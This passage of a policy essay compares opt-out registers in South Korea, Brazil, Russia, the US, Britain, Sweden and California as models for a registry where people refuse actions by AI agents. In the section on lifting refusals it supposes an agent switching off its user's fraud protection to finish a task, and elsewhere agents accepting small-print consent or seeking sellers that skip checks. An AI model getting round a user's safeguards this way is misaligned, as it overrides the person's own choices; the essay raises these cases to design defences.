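Lawmakers could also avoid setting a default by requiring banks to ask every new customer whether they want to block new credit in their name. The customer would have to answer yes or no before the account opened. This would reach people who would never look for a registry, and the record would still show what they had chosen. Banks would have to ask existing customers separately, perhaps the next time they logged in.

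## Does a compulsory check work? Blocks in South Korea, Brazil and Russia

A US credit freeze binds the credit bureaus but not the lenders. Since 2024, South Korea, Brazil and Russia have each set up a register where a person can make one request that every participating bank or lender must check for before opening an account or granting a loan. If the request is there, the bank or lender must refuse. About 25 million people have used these registers. None of them has a setting for AI agents, but they are the closest working models for the central register Denise would need.

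### South Korea's three blocks

South Korea introduced its first block, on loans, on 23 August 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Preventing Loan Scams with Simple Registration Process... Implementation of Safe Blocking Service* describes the kind of theft regulators wanted to prevent. A man tapped a link in a text message that looked like a wedding invitation, and the link installed software that stole his details. The thieves used them to pass identity checks through his phone, then took out loans and cashed in deposits at three banks. They got about 100 million won, roughly $75,000, and he noticed four days later.

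To set the loan block, a customer originally had to prove their identity at a branch of a bank they already used. The block takes effect at once at 4,012 financial institutions, which must refuse new personal loans, credit cards, instalment plans and loans secured on savings in that customer's name. To borrow again, the customer can go to the nearest branch of any bank in the scheme. Staff check whether a scammer is behind the request before they lift the block. Customers get a reminder every six months that the block is in place.

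The second block, which began on 12 March 2025, stops anyone from opening a current account remotely in the customer's name. It covers 3,613 institutions, which check for it in real time. Criminals want such accounts to steal from the person named on them and to receive money from other victims. The Asia Business Daily's *Accounts Opened and Abused Without My Knowledge, Preemptive Blocking Becomes Possible* describes a scammer who posed as a man's son and got him to install software that stole his details. The gang took out a cheap phone contract in his name, used the phone and a forged identity card to open an account at an internet bank, and moved tens of millions of won out of his savings.

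A block like this could avoid one of the hardest problems with AI agents, recognising them. Because it stops all remote applications, it stops every AI agent without anyone having to detect one. It also stops the customer from applying online, but they can still open an account by going to a branch, which software can't do.

The third block, from 14 November 2025, covers open banking, the shared system through which an app can view and move a customer's money at several banks. The Asia Business Daily's *Suhyup Bank Launches Open Banking Safe Block Service* explains that the customer sees a list of their accounts and picks the institutions to block. The block also covers any account they open there later. It would cut off an AI agent that worked through open banking, but also a budgeting app the customer wanted to keep using. It wouldn't affect an agent that logged in with the customer's own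 password.

### Why Korean sign-ups jumped

Enrollment in the loan block started slowly. The Korea Times' *Nearly 90,000 subscribed to anti-financial fraud service* (2024) reported 89,817 users in just under a month. There were about 310,000 by March 2025 and 2.55 million two months later.

The regulators attribute this to the April hack of SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier. Their explanation is plausible because Koreans often use their phones to prove their identity online, and the wedding invitation case shows how a thief can exploit this.

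But signing up had also become much easier. In August 2024 customers had to go to a branch, whereas by May 2025 they could use a banking app. Nobody seems to have tested how many people would have signed up after the hack if they had still needed to visit a branch, so the sign-ups can't be attributed to the hack alone.

Sign-ups slowed once the scare had passed. A consumer alert from South Korea's financial regulators (2025) gives what appear to be the latest official figures. At the end of October 2025, about 3.18 million people, or around 7% of adults, had the loan block, and about 2.52 million had the account block. The regulators issued the alert after a data leak at the online retailer Coupang and used it to advertise all three blocks, evidently having learned that people pay attention after a scare.

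People complained that South Korea's original loan block, which they used to stop thieves from borrowing in their name, also stopped them from getting a new credit card themselves. In May 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that customers would be able to leave cards out of the block. Authorised relatives would also be able to set and lift blocks for people who cannot easily visit a branch or use an app.

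Before the hack, people aged 60 and over made up 53% of those with the loan block, which eases the worry that a voluntary register would attract only the young and well informed. There seems to be no age breakdown for the millions who joined afterwards.

### Brazil's switch

Brazil's central bank launched BC Protege+ on 1 December 2025. People turn on the protection on the central bank's website after logging in with their gov.br account, which Brazilians use for government services. The account must be silver or gold, the two higher levels, and have two-step verification switched on, according to a guide from Sophus.

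The protection is tied to the person's taxpayer number, and companies can protect their own numbers in the same way. Banks and payment firms must look up the number before they open a current, savings or payment account, or add someone to an existing account as a holder or representative. Two regulations from 2025, named in Brownpipe's *Banco Central cria sistema para prevenir abertura de contas fraudulentas*, make the lookup compulsory. Existing accounts carry on as before, and the protection doesn't block accounts for receiving wages or benefits.

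Users can also see which institutions have looked them up. Korean customers don't appear to have a similar record, which could be valuable against AI agents. If a thief's agent applied to thirty banks in one night, the victim could find all thirty listed the next morning. An alert would be better, though, because the victim would have to think of checking the list.

The lookups seem to cause little trouble. Imenes (2025), in *BC Protege+ bloqueia 3.170 tentativas de abertura de contas falsas*, reports that institutions made 3.04 million in the first three days, when the service had only 193,800 users. A register of refusals has to handle enquiries about everyone, including the great majority who have refused nothing, and Brazil's did so from its first week.

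People had turned on the protection a million times by February 2026, according to *BC Protege+ tem 1 milhão de ativações em apenas 2 meses* (Imenes, 2026). Even if each activation came from a different adult, that would be under 1% of Brazil's adults.

### Does a refusal mean a fraud?

In its first month, BC Protege+ led institutions to refuse more than 111,000 requests. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Brazil’s BC Protege+ Blocks Fake Bank Accounts Before They Can Be Opened* describes all of these as attempted fraud. Imenes's headline does the same for the 3,170 refusals in the first three days.

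Some of them must have been fraud, but the figure is a count of all requests that met a block. Honest customers could add to it, because people forget that they have turned on a protection or don't realise that it will stop them too. ARQ's *What is BC Protege+ and how does it protect your CPF*, a help page from a finance app, tells new customers to expect a refusal if they have the protection on. They must then switch it off, wait one to five minutes and carry on with their application.

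Other refusals may not involve a new account. FitBank's *BC Protege +*, a technical guide from a company that runs banking systems for other firms, shows that a block can also stop a business from adding a signatory or a customer from changing key details. FitBank checks when someone applies and again before it activates the account, and a thief or a confused customer may try several banks in a row. It isn't clear how the central bank counts repeated refusals.

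The total also looks high for fraud alone. There were at most a million activations by the end of the first month, so 111,000 refusals is at least one for every nine activations. It would be surprising if criminals had tried to open accounts in that many of these people's names within a few weeks. The people who signed up may well have been at higher risk than most, since a recent data theft is a good reason to do so, but a fair share of the refusals probably came from people who forgot they had activated the block.

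The central bank could fairly easily estimate how many of the refusals stopped fraud, because it knows who has looked up each number and when each user has switched the protection off. If someone switches it off an hour after a refusal and the same bank then opens the account, the refusal probably stopped a genuine customer. If the block stays on and the person says they never applied, it probably stopped a thief. Until the central bank publishes such an estimate, the 111,000 refusals are good evidence that institutions obey the register but much weaker evidence of how many frauds it prevented.

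### Russia's ban on lending

Russia's version, the self-ban, began on 1 March 2025 and covers consumer loans. People set it on Gosuslugi, the government services portal, or at a public service centre. They can ban loans from banks, from microfinance companies, which make small and expensive loans, or from both. They can also limit the ban to loans taken out online.

The Bank of Russia's guide to the self-ban (2024) describes how the check works. The portal sends the request to all the main credit bureaus, and the ban takes effect the day after they record it. When someone applies for a loan, the lender asks for their taxpayer number and confirms with the tax service that it belongs to them. The lender must then check the number with all of those bureaus. If any of them reports a ban, the lender must refuse the loan and give the reason.

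This system avoids two weaknesses of American credit freezes. People make one request instead of three, and a thief cannot look for a bureau where the victim forgot to place a freeze. The tax service's check should also make it harder to combine a real number with an invented name.

In Russia, a lender that ignores a ban in force also cannot demand repayment, and neither can a company that buys the debt. This settles the legal question that would trouble Denise most. The borrower can also have the loan removed from their credit history. A lender therefore has a strong reason to check even if it is never inspected, and the victim doesn't have to argue about whether the lender had notice of the ban.

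The ban doesn't cover mortgages, loans secured on a vehicle, or student loans that go straight to a school or university, because the central bank considers fraud unlikely in those cases. It also doesn't stop anyone from drawing on a credit card they already have, so a thief who gets into an existing account can still run up a debt.

Many Russians signed up quickly. Bank of Russia's *Self-ban on loans and microloans* (2025) reports 8.1 million users in the first month, and Business Magazine's *Over 21 million Russians impose self-ban on credit borrowing* (2026) puts the total at 21 million by late January. That is about 18% of adults, compared with roughly 10% of Americans who have a credit freeze after almost two decades. Most Russians could sign up through a portal they already had a login for, which must have helped.

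About 92% of the first month's users chose the full ban, which covers online and in-person loans from both banks and microfinance companies. Many gave up little by doing so, since 44% had no loan at the time. People whose only debts were to microfinance companies made up less than 1% of users, but about 12% of all borrowers at the end of 2025, based on figures in Business Magazine's *Retail Borrowers in Banks and Microfinance Institutions Drop by 1.1 Million* (2026). The ban has therefore hardly reached people who rely on the most expensive loans, probably because they expect to need another one.

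Uzbekistan has a similar ban, and its use grew even more abruptly. Kun.uz's *Over 2.2 million people in Uzbekistan activate voluntary self-ban on loans* (2026) reports 33,000 users in July 2025, 438,000 at the start of 2026 and 2.2 million on 1 April. Only 9% were over 56, so the large share of older people in South Korea's early figures doesn't hold everywhere.

### How much of the fall in Russian fraud is due to the ban?

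In February 2026 the head of Russia's central bank, Elvira Nabiullina, said that credit fraud had fallen by 40%. According to Business Magazine's *Credit Fraud Falls by 40%* (2026), she attributed the fall to the measures taken by lawmakers and the financial industry in general, rather than to the self-ban specifically.

The ban probably cannot explain all of the reported drop in fraud. If the 18% of adults who used the ban had previously faced the same risk as everyone else, and the ban stopped every fraudulent loan in their names, fraud would fall by 18%, less than half of the reported drop. The effect would be smaller if thieves moved on to people without a ban, or if some users had lifted theirs. It could be larger if the people who signed up had been unusually likely victims.

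Several other things changed at about the same time. Since September 2025, Russian lenders have had to wait four hours before paying out consumer loans above 50,000 roubles and two days for loans above 200,000. The delay protects everyone, including people who have never heard of the self-ban. Large banks were also suspending about 330,000 transactions a month, up from 300,000 a year earlier. The number of borrowers fell by 1.1 million in the second half of 2025, but that drop of about 2% is too small to matter much.

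The self-ban probably prevented some fraud, because lenders have a strong reason not to make loans they can't collect, but how much it prevented is unknown. The credit bureaus could estimate this by comparing fraud against people who set a ban in March 2025 with fraud against similar people who set one six months later, but no such study appears to exist.

### Korean fraud kept rising

The South Korean figures look much worse for the blocks. Lee (2026), in *Fraud-linked bank accounts surge despite regulator's warning*, reports that more than 7,700 accounts at nine large banks were linked to financial fraud in the first quarter of 2026. The figure was 3,784 a year earlier, when the account block had just begun.

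Another count, in Financial News' *Internet Banks Targeted by Criminals for Easy Account Opening* (2026), shows a longer rise, from 19,678 such accounts at seven banks in 2020 to 68,582 in 2025. Both counts went up, but they must use different definitions, since seven banks could hardly have had 68,582 in 2025 if nine had fewer than 4,000 in the first quarter of that year.

Losses from voice phishing, the Korean term for phone scams, also rose in 2025, by 47% to 1.26 trillion won, according to police figures quoted by the law firm Daeryun (2026).

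This doesn't show that the account block fails for people who have it. Financial News counts any account that a victim's money passed through, and many of those accounts were already open or belonged to people who had lent them out. Daeryun wrote its article to warn such people, who can become suspects themselves. A block on new accounts doesn't stop someone from handing over the card to an old account for a fee. Banks have also increased their monitoring, so part of the rise could be due to better detection. KakaoBank said it had more than doubled its monitoring staff.

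The account block's small reach matters more, since about 6% of Korean adults had one in October 2025. As with a credit freeze, a gang that can't use one person's name can try another's, so nearly everyone would need a block before such accounts became scarce.

The one faint sign of improvement is a 4% fall in losses in the second half of 2025, when millions of people had the blocks. *Case Study*, from the mobile industry's trade body GSMA, gives police figures of 642 billion won in losses for the first half of the year, which leaves about 616 billion for the second. The fall could easily be chance. A bigger fall in 2026 wouldn't prove much either, because in October 2025 South Korea also began sharing data on suspected scams between banks, phone companies and the police. The Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over joint meeting on anti-voice phishing measures* (2026)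 credits that system with preventing about 66 billion won of losses by July.

A better test would compare people with and without the block. The Korea Credit Information Services, which keeps the register, presumably knows who has one, and the police know in whose names criminals have opened accounts. If almost none of the new fraudulent accounts were opened in the names of people who had a block at the time, the check works, whatever happens to the national total.

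### Loans and accounts the register doesn't reach

The Korean loan block doesn't cover lenders that have registered only with a local government, because they don't send their records to the central credit register. This gap matters because some scammers already send their victims to smaller money lenders. In December 2024 the Financial Supervisory Service (2024) and the police warned of criminals who talked older people into borrowing against their homes, often from such lenders, and then took the money.

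One of their scripts is particularly relevant to a register. The caller, posing as an official, tells the victim that criminals have used their account and that the authorities have therefore blocked all loans in their name. The caller then tells the victim to apply for a loan to check that the block works. If the loan comes through, the caller says that the money must be illegal and has to go to the treasury. The alert doesn't link the script to the official loan block, but a person who really has a block might find the script more convincing.

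Accounts in the name of a group are another gap. South Korean banks let informal associations open accounts, and some people have chosen association names that shorten to an ordinary person's name. The Financial Supervisory Service (2026) describes an estate agent who opened such an account under a landlord's name and collected deposits from tenants, who saw the name they expected. The landlord's own block would presumably not have helped, since the account belonged to an association.

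### When the victim lifts the block

Scammers in Russia have started to use the self-ban as a pretext. According to Kommersant (2026), they pose as staff of the government portal or a credit bureau and offer to set up or lift a ban. The victim then receives a code by text message and reads it out, which lets the scammers into the victim's portal account. They can then apply for a loan or register a SIM card in the victim's name.

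Offering to set up a ban is the cleverer version, because it works on careful people who don't have one yet. They think they are protecting themselves, and nothing on their file stops the loan that follows.

Scammers need a different story for people who already have a ban. In June the Russian senator Artem Sheikin listed several they might use, including a "mistaken restriction", a credit history check and compensation that the victim can receive only once the ban is lifted (Vesti.ru, 2026). The victim then lifts the ban without realising that this makes a loan possible. Neither report says how often this happens, so they don't show that bans are easy to defeat. Bans presumably get in scammers' way, since scammers try to persuade people to lift them.

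Russian law makes a loan uncollectable only if the lender made it while a ban was in force. A victim who was tricked into lifting the ban loses that protection and has to argue that they were deceived. The stronger a ban's consequences, the more a thief has to gain from getting it lifted first.

### Three ways to lift a refusal

The registers differ most in how people lift a block:

| Country | Setting the block | Lifting it | When lifting takes effect |
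|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | At a branch or in a banking app | In person at a branch, where staff look for signs of a scam | At once |
| Brazil | On the central bank's website, with a gov.br login | The same way | Within about five minutes |
| Russia | On the government portal or at a public service centre | With a stronger electronic signature from a phone app, or on paper at a centre | On the second day after the bureaus record it |

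Brazil's rule is the most convenient and the easiest for an AI agent to get past. Suppose Denise lived in São Paulo and had turned on BC Protege+ a year ago. She asks an agent to move her savings to a bank that pays more interest. The agent picks one and applies, but the bank refuses. Bitso's *What is BC Protege+ and how does it work in Brazil* explains that the bank has to tell the applicant why.

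An agent trying to finish a task could follow this explanation as instructions: go to the central bank's website, switch off the protection, wait five minutes and apply again. Anthropic found its own models working around restrictions in similar ways instead of stopping. No agent is known to have lifted a block in Brazil, but doing so would take no unusual technical ability.

Two-step verification should stop an agent that has only Denise's password. It helps less if the agent works in a browser where she has already logged in, or if she approves the login on her phone because she assumes the agent needs it to compare interest rates. She would then have confirmed that she wanted to log in, but not that she wanted to lift her refusal.

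The Korean rule strikes the right balance between setting and lifting a block. People can set one from home, but they must go to a bank branch with an identity card to lift it, which an AI agent can't do. A scammer can still send the victim to the branch, and the regulators rely on the staff to notice. The rule is harder on people who can't travel or who live far from a branch, though some of them could send an authorised relative.

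Russia relies on a signature and a delay. To lift a ban, a person who has logged in to the portal must also sign the request with an electronic signature, usually from an app called Goskey. Getting a signature requires a smartphone, a verified portal account and the phone number linked to it. An agent with only the portal password would therefore fail, though one that could also operate the person's phone might succeed.

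If someone asks on a Monday to lift a ban on borrowing, it ends on Wednesday. The Bank of Russia's guide gives three reasons for the wait: to prevent people from lifting a ban and borrowing in one go, to protect those acting under pressure, and to leave time for second thoughts. All three concern people. A scammer would struggle to keep a victim frightened and away from their family for two days, but an AI agent can try again on Wednesday.

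A delay helps against an agent only if the person finds out in time. The Russian credit bureaus send a notice on the day they record the change, but it goes to the person's account on the government portal. An agent with the portal login could read the notice before the person did. A notice sent by post, or to a phone number the agent can't reach, would make the two-day delay much more useful.

The Russian system also removes too much protection at once, because a person can only lift all their bans together. To limit the gap to that Wednesday, they have to request a new ban before 10 p.m. that day, and it starts on Thursday.

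For new accounts and loans, Denise's registry could combine the Korean and Russian rules. She would set her refusal in an app and lift it for one named bank, either at a branch or with a live fingerprint check on her own phone. The screen would show a plain-language warning that she was about to remove a protection. The registry would also notify her through a second channel and, unless she had gone to a branch, wait a day before lifting the refusal. Someone who opens an account every five years could tolerate these steps.

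The bank could also tell the applicant only that it can't proceed, and send the reason to the contact details Denise left with the registry, so that she would hear about the block before her agent did. The bank has to give a reason for a refusal, but it doesn't have to give it to whoever filled in the form.

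## Can those who ignore a list be stopped? Telemarketing, email, gambling and data brokers

A bank, lender or credit bureau checks for credit freezes and account blocks, and regulators know where to find these institutions. Other refusal lists rely on the party that people want to avoid. A telemarketer is supposed to check the list before dialling a number, but can call without checking. Such a list protects people only if most callers obey it or the authorities can catch those who don't.

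Parts of a registry for AI agents would have the same weakness. If the law required the company behind Denise's budgeting app to check for her refusal before switching on an agent, her protection would depend largely on whether the company obeyed.

### How the Do Not Call Registry works

The US National Do Not Call Registry opened on 27 June 2003. People can register a number for free, online or by calling from the phone they want to protect. People registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days and about 52 million by the end of September, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025).

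By September 2025 the list held 258.5 million numbers. The number of people must be lower, because many have registered more than one number and the FTC removes an old number only after a phone company has reassigned it. Even so, far more people have joined the list than have used any credit freeze or account block. Registrations originally lasted five years, but Congress made them permanent in 2008, before any had expired.

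At least every 31 days, a telemarketer must download the registered numbers for the area codes it wants to call and delete them from its own calling list (FTC, *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book*, 2025). The first five area codes are free. Since October 2026, each additional one has cost $85, and access to the whole country has cost $23,425 (Rijo, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*, 2026). In the 2025 fiscal year, 9,725 organisations used the list, and 1,834 of them paid.

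A monthly download is cheap and works well enough for sales calls, where the delay means, at worst, a few more weeks of interruptions. It would be too slow for new credit, where lenders would have to look Denise up when they receive an application, as Brazilian banks do.

The list has never covered every unwanted call. Charities, political groups and survey companies may ignore it. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry*, a 2004 guide for businesses, explains that a company may also call someone for 18 months after their last purchase, delivery or payment, and for three months after an enquiry. Written permission overrides the registration too. A company relying on these exceptions must stop calling anyone who tells it to.

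The exception for existing customers confuses people. The FTC notes that they may forget a single brief purchase, or not realise that two companies with different names belong to the same business. They then think the caller has broken the law. An exception like this would be worse in a registry for agents, because you can't tell from Denise's old purchases whether she wants Muse to make new ones.

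### Who signed up, and where the calls went

The list worked in its early years. In a Harris poll in early 2004, 92% of people who had registered said they were getting fewer sales calls. *Has the Do Not Call Registry Turned Out To Be a Survey* (Farbman 2005) estimates that 45% of landline numbers were on the list by then, and reports that most people who had signed up believed it worked. These polls relied on people's memories, but a large drop in dinnertime calls is fairly easy to notice.

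Varian, Wallenberg and Woroch's *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?* matched registered phone numbers to demographic data by location and compared sign-up rates between counties. Sign-ups were more common where people had higher incomes and more education. In a survey reported in Chief Marketer's *Older and Wealthier Consumers Most Likely to Sign Up for DNC List*, half of all consumers planned to register, compared with 56% of those aged 55 and over and 63% of those with household incomes above $60,000.

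The gaps are small compared with those for credit freezes, probably because everybody knew they were getting sales calls. Refusing AI agents protects people from something most have never experienced, so take-up will probably be more like that of credit freezes.

People who joined the do-not-call list may have caused those who didn't to get more sales calls. Goh, Hui and Png's *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* tested this using the gap between the list's opening in June 2003 and its enforcement that autumn. A 1% increase in the first wave of registrations was associated with a 3.1% increase in later ones. The likely reason, according to Hui's *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?* (2014), is that the list separates people who don't want sales calls from people who might. The remaining households become more attractive to call, and the extra calls push some of them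 to register too.

The 3.1% applies to a much smaller number than the 1%, because far fewer people joined later. The list held about 52 million numbers at the end of September and about 60 million by the end of the year. On those totals, 1% more early registrations would be 520,000 numbers and 3.1% more later ones would be about 250,000, or roughly one extra later registration for every two extra early ones. The study counted registrations rather than calls. Neighbours may have copied each other, although the researchers ran several tests to rule out other explanations.

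A registry for agents could similarly shift the burden onto people who haven't registered. Thieves would move on to them, and a company could treat everyone missing from the list as willing to have an agent. The law could prevent companies from doing this by stating that not registering doesn't count as agreeing to anything.

### Cheap calls and false numbers

Internet calling weakened the list by making calls cheap from anywhere in the world. A caller can use software to dial thousands of numbers and play a recording, so a scam can make money even if almost everybody hangs up. The same technology lets callers display a false number, which is called "spoofing", so a call from abroad can look like one from a neighbour or a bank.

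The FTC received about 63,000 complaints a month about robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, at the end of 2009 and more than 375,000 a month in 2017. Complaints then fell to about 92,000 a month in the 2024 fiscal year, before rising to 133,000 in 2025. Complaints are an imperfect measure of the number of robocalls, since people may stop complaining when they think nothing will happen.

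Americans still received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Some were legal and useful, such as pharmacy reminders. But a recorded sales call is generally illegal without the recipient's written consent, even if the number isn't on the do-not-call list. Criminals who already ignore that rule have little reason to pay $23,425 for the list.

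### Consent in the small print

Callers who want to appear legal can get people to agree to the calls without noticing. Suppose Denise visits a website that compares car insurance. Before showing any prices, it asks for her phone number and has her click "Get my quotes". Small print next to the button says she agrees to calls from the site and its "marketing partners", who are named only on another page. The site sells her details and her supposed consent, and a company she has never heard of can claim she gave it written permission.

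In a 2022 case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, found a partner list with 5,329 names. The FCC then adopted a rule that would have required separate consent for each seller, but a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025, days before it was due to take effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought individual cases against the practice. In 2023 the marketing company Fluent agreed to pay $2.5 million after the FTC accused it of running a "consent farm", which drew people in with offers of jobs and free goods.

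Withdrawing consent can be harder than giving it. The Congressional Research Service describes a rule under which a single "stop" would end all automated calls and texts from a company, but the FCC has delayed that part of the rule until 31 January 2027. Until then, someone who replies "stop" to a company's text may have to refuse its calls separately.

AI agents could make this problem worse. If Denise asks Muse to find cheaper car insurance, it may fill in the form and click the button, because the site shows no prices otherwise. She would then have "agreed" to the calls without seeing the small print. A registry for agents needs a rule that only the person can lift a refusal, and only on the registry's own page, whatever a website's terms say.

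### What enforcement and signed calls achieved

Since 2003 the FTC has sued 570 companies and 449 individuals over unwanted sales calls and collected nearly $400 million. That averages about $18 million a year, roughly what law-abiding firms paid for access to the Do Not Call list in 2025.

The FCC has had even more trouble collecting its fines, because it must ask the Department of Justice to go to court. The department actively pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Prosecutors often couldn't find the caller. In 2024 the department recovered $9.9 million from a man in Idaho, but a $10 million penalty against a company went unpaid because it had no money.

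The authorities have therefore turned to the phone companies that carry the calls. Since June 2021 large ones have had to sign calls on their internet-based networks under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. When someone makes a call, their phone company attaches a digital signature and a rating:

- A means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the number.
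- C means that it can vouch for neither, as with many calls from abroad.

The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the rating to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as probable spam or block it. The signature helps show where a call came from but does not show what the caller wants.

Five years later, only 54.8% of calls arrive signed, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of phone companies. Older networks can't carry the signature, so calls that cross them lose it. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) puts the share of signed calls at 85% between the largest carriers and 17.5% between smaller ones, where robocallers can hide.

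The ratings are somewhat informative, since robocalls made up 1.6% of calls rated A and 7.8% of those rated C in the TransNexus data. But the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71% of those calls. Signed permissions for AI agents could fail in the same way if a careless provider signs on its users' behalf.

The FCC can cut off a phone company that breaks the rules, which is a much stronger threat than an unpaid fine. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,300 phone companies from a database, and other companies may not accept calls from any company that isn't listed there. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers. Since December 2025 every carrier has also had to block calls that appear to come from numbers never used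 for outgoing calls, such as a bank's helpline. In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to close gaps in the signing system, the FCC concedes that its measures are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them".

These measures probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much. The Congressional Research Service credits call signing with a fall of about 11% in illegal, high-volume robocalls between 2021 and 2022. But automated texts, which call signing doesn't cover, rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. AI agents could similarly move to whichever channel has the weakest checks, such as a bank's call centre.

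### Why the FTC advised against a do-not-email registry

In December 2003, a few months after the Do Not Call list opened, Congress asked the FTC to plan a similar list for email. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against it, concluding that a list would not reduce spam and might increase it. Before reaching this conclusion, the agency interviewed more than 80 people, demanded data from seven large internet providers and hired three computer scientists.

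Its main reason was that nobody could reliably find the senders. Spammers could falsify everything in an email except the recipient's address, and many sent their messages through strangers' hijacked computers. One internet provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only 2.6 million of them to anyone. It identified 271 senders, but had enough evidence to sue or warn only 91. Finding those 91 took about 12,100 hours of work, or 133 hours each.

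The FTC thought the do-not-call list worked because most telemarketers were legitimate businesses and because the phone system recorded who was calling for billing. In 2004, only the most sophisticated telemarketers could fake their number without a phone company's help. Internet calling later made callers much harder to identify, a problem the FTC had already described with email senders.

The other reason was that spammers would use the list to find people. There was no directory of email addresses, so a list of working ones would be valuable. Even at one cent each, 300 million addresses would be worth $3 million. Consumers Union said it would tell all 42 million *Consumer Reports* subscribers not to join if the FTC gave marketers a copy of such a list.

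Keeping the list of registered email addresses secret wouldn't have stopped spammers from using it to find real addresses. If marketers had sent their own lists to the FTC to have registered addresses removed, a spammer could have submitted a million guesses and identified real addresses by checking which ones the FTC removed.

Several companies suggested hashing the addresses on the list, which turns each one into a string of characters that nobody can practically reverse. But the same address always produces the same string, so a spammer could guess an address, hash it, and check whether the result was on the list. The FTC also considered planting secret addresses in the list to reveal misuse, but by the time one of them received spam, the list would already have leaked.

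The FTC recommended working on a way to verify where emails came from before considering a list again. It never created one.

### Do both reasons apply to AI agents?

The difficulty of finding senders applies fully to a rule requiring agents themselves to check the registry. Meta and OpenAI are easy to find, so a duty on them could work for Muse and Dots. A thief running a model on a computer abroad would be as hard to find as a spammer was in 2003, and would not check.

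It applies partly when a shop or bank enforces the block on the agent. The shop or bank is easy to find, but it still has to recognise the agent. The FTC considered a comparable plan for email, in which internet providers would block all commercial messages to people who had refused them, but thought it was impractical at the time. A provider would have had to work out which messages were commercial, much as a bank has to work out which visitors are software.

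It hardly applies when the block is on the act itself, such as taking out any new credit, because the lender checks for the block and nobody has to find the thief.

A stolen identity is worth less to a thief once its owner has refused new credit, whereas an email address was worth more to a spammer once it appeared on the list. But a thief who could freely search the registry of refusals could still use it to remove those people from a stolen database and concentrate on the rest.

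The registry therefore shouldn't give out copies of its list the way the Do Not Call registry does. It should answer one query at a time, only from firms with a duty to check, and keep a record of who asked. A thief could still find out whether someone had registered a refusal by applying for credit in that person's name, but only for one person at a time, and the registry would alert each victim who had registered one.

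Ordinary hashing would be even weaker here than it was for email. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. A computer that hashed a million numbers a second could hash them all in less than 17 minutes and then read a leaked list.

The FTC worried most about children's addresses, because a list that marked them could have helped predators. A refusal registry would have a similar problem if it recorded that Denise's father had dementia or that someone else managed his affairs, when the bank needs to know only that it must refuse.

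### Gambling sites that don't check

Gambling self-exclusion lets people ask betting companies not to let them gamble. Britain's Gambling Commission has required every licensed online operator to use a self-exclusion scheme called GAMSTOP since 31 March 2020. A person signs up for six months, a year or five years and can't cancel early. More than 500,000 people had registered by the end of 2024. Sweden's scheme, Spelpaus, began in January 2019 and had passed 100,000 users by 2024. It identifies people by their Swedish personal identity number, so a gambler can't get round it with a new email address.

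The duty works on licensed companies because they are easy to find and can lose their licences. In 2022 the Gambling Commission fined Sky Betting and Gaming £1.17 million for emailing an offer of free spins to recipients who included about 41,000 customers who had excluded themselves.

Unlicensed sites abroad don't check either register. Some websites even advertise lists of casinos "not on GAMSTOP", using the exclusion scheme to find customers. In a 2020 Swedish survey, Anders Håkansson and Vendela Henzel found that 38% of people who had used Spelpaus had gambled during their exclusion. This suggests that determined people can often gamble despite excluding themselves. But few people in the sample had used Spelpaus, and some may have bought lottery tickets or played other games it doesn't cover, so the figure doesn't measure play on unlicensed sites.

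In these cases people try to get round their own refusals. Something similar could happen with an agent Denise chose herself, even if she doesn't want it to or know about it. If she has refused purchases by agents and a large shop turns Muse away, Muse may look for another seller and find one that doesn't check.

### Two browser signals

Do Not Track and the Global Privacy Control are almost the same technology, and a website can read either one with almost no effort. Do Not Track signaled that the user objected to tracking. California requires businesses to accept certain opt-out signals, including the Global Privacy Control.

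Firefox added Do Not Track in 2011, and the other large browsers followed. In a 2018 survey of 503 American adults by the search company DuckDuckGo, almost a quarter said they had turned it on. But no US law required websites to obey it, and companies couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned it on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer reflected a user's choice. Yahoo stopped honouring it in 2014, the group writing the standard closed in 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

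The Global Privacy Control signal appeared in 2020, after California passed a privacy law that could make it binding. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal. The farm supply chain Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025 in a case that also involved opt-out signals.

Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers in 2025 and found that 12 appeared to ignore opt-out requests sent through Global Privacy Control. Compliance was still much better than with Do Not Track. The two signals are very similar, so the law is the most likely reason for the difference. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer such a signal, so people won't have to install an extension.

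### California's deletion system

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. In January 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency, now CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP. Californians can use it to tell more than 600 active brokers, with one request, to delete their personal data and stop selling it.

CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that a person requests deletion by entering details such as their name and email address, which takes less than ten minutes. The system hashes these details, and brokers download the list of hashes and compare it with their own records. Since 1 August, brokers have had to delete any matching data within 45 days. A broker can still learn which people in its records have made requests, but every broker must register, so CalPrivacy at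 least knows who has downloaded the list.

A broker may miss someone if its records contain an old email address or a misspelt name. People can make a match more likely by adding details, such as a car's identification number. Matching would be easier for Denise's registry, since lenders already ask for an official number.

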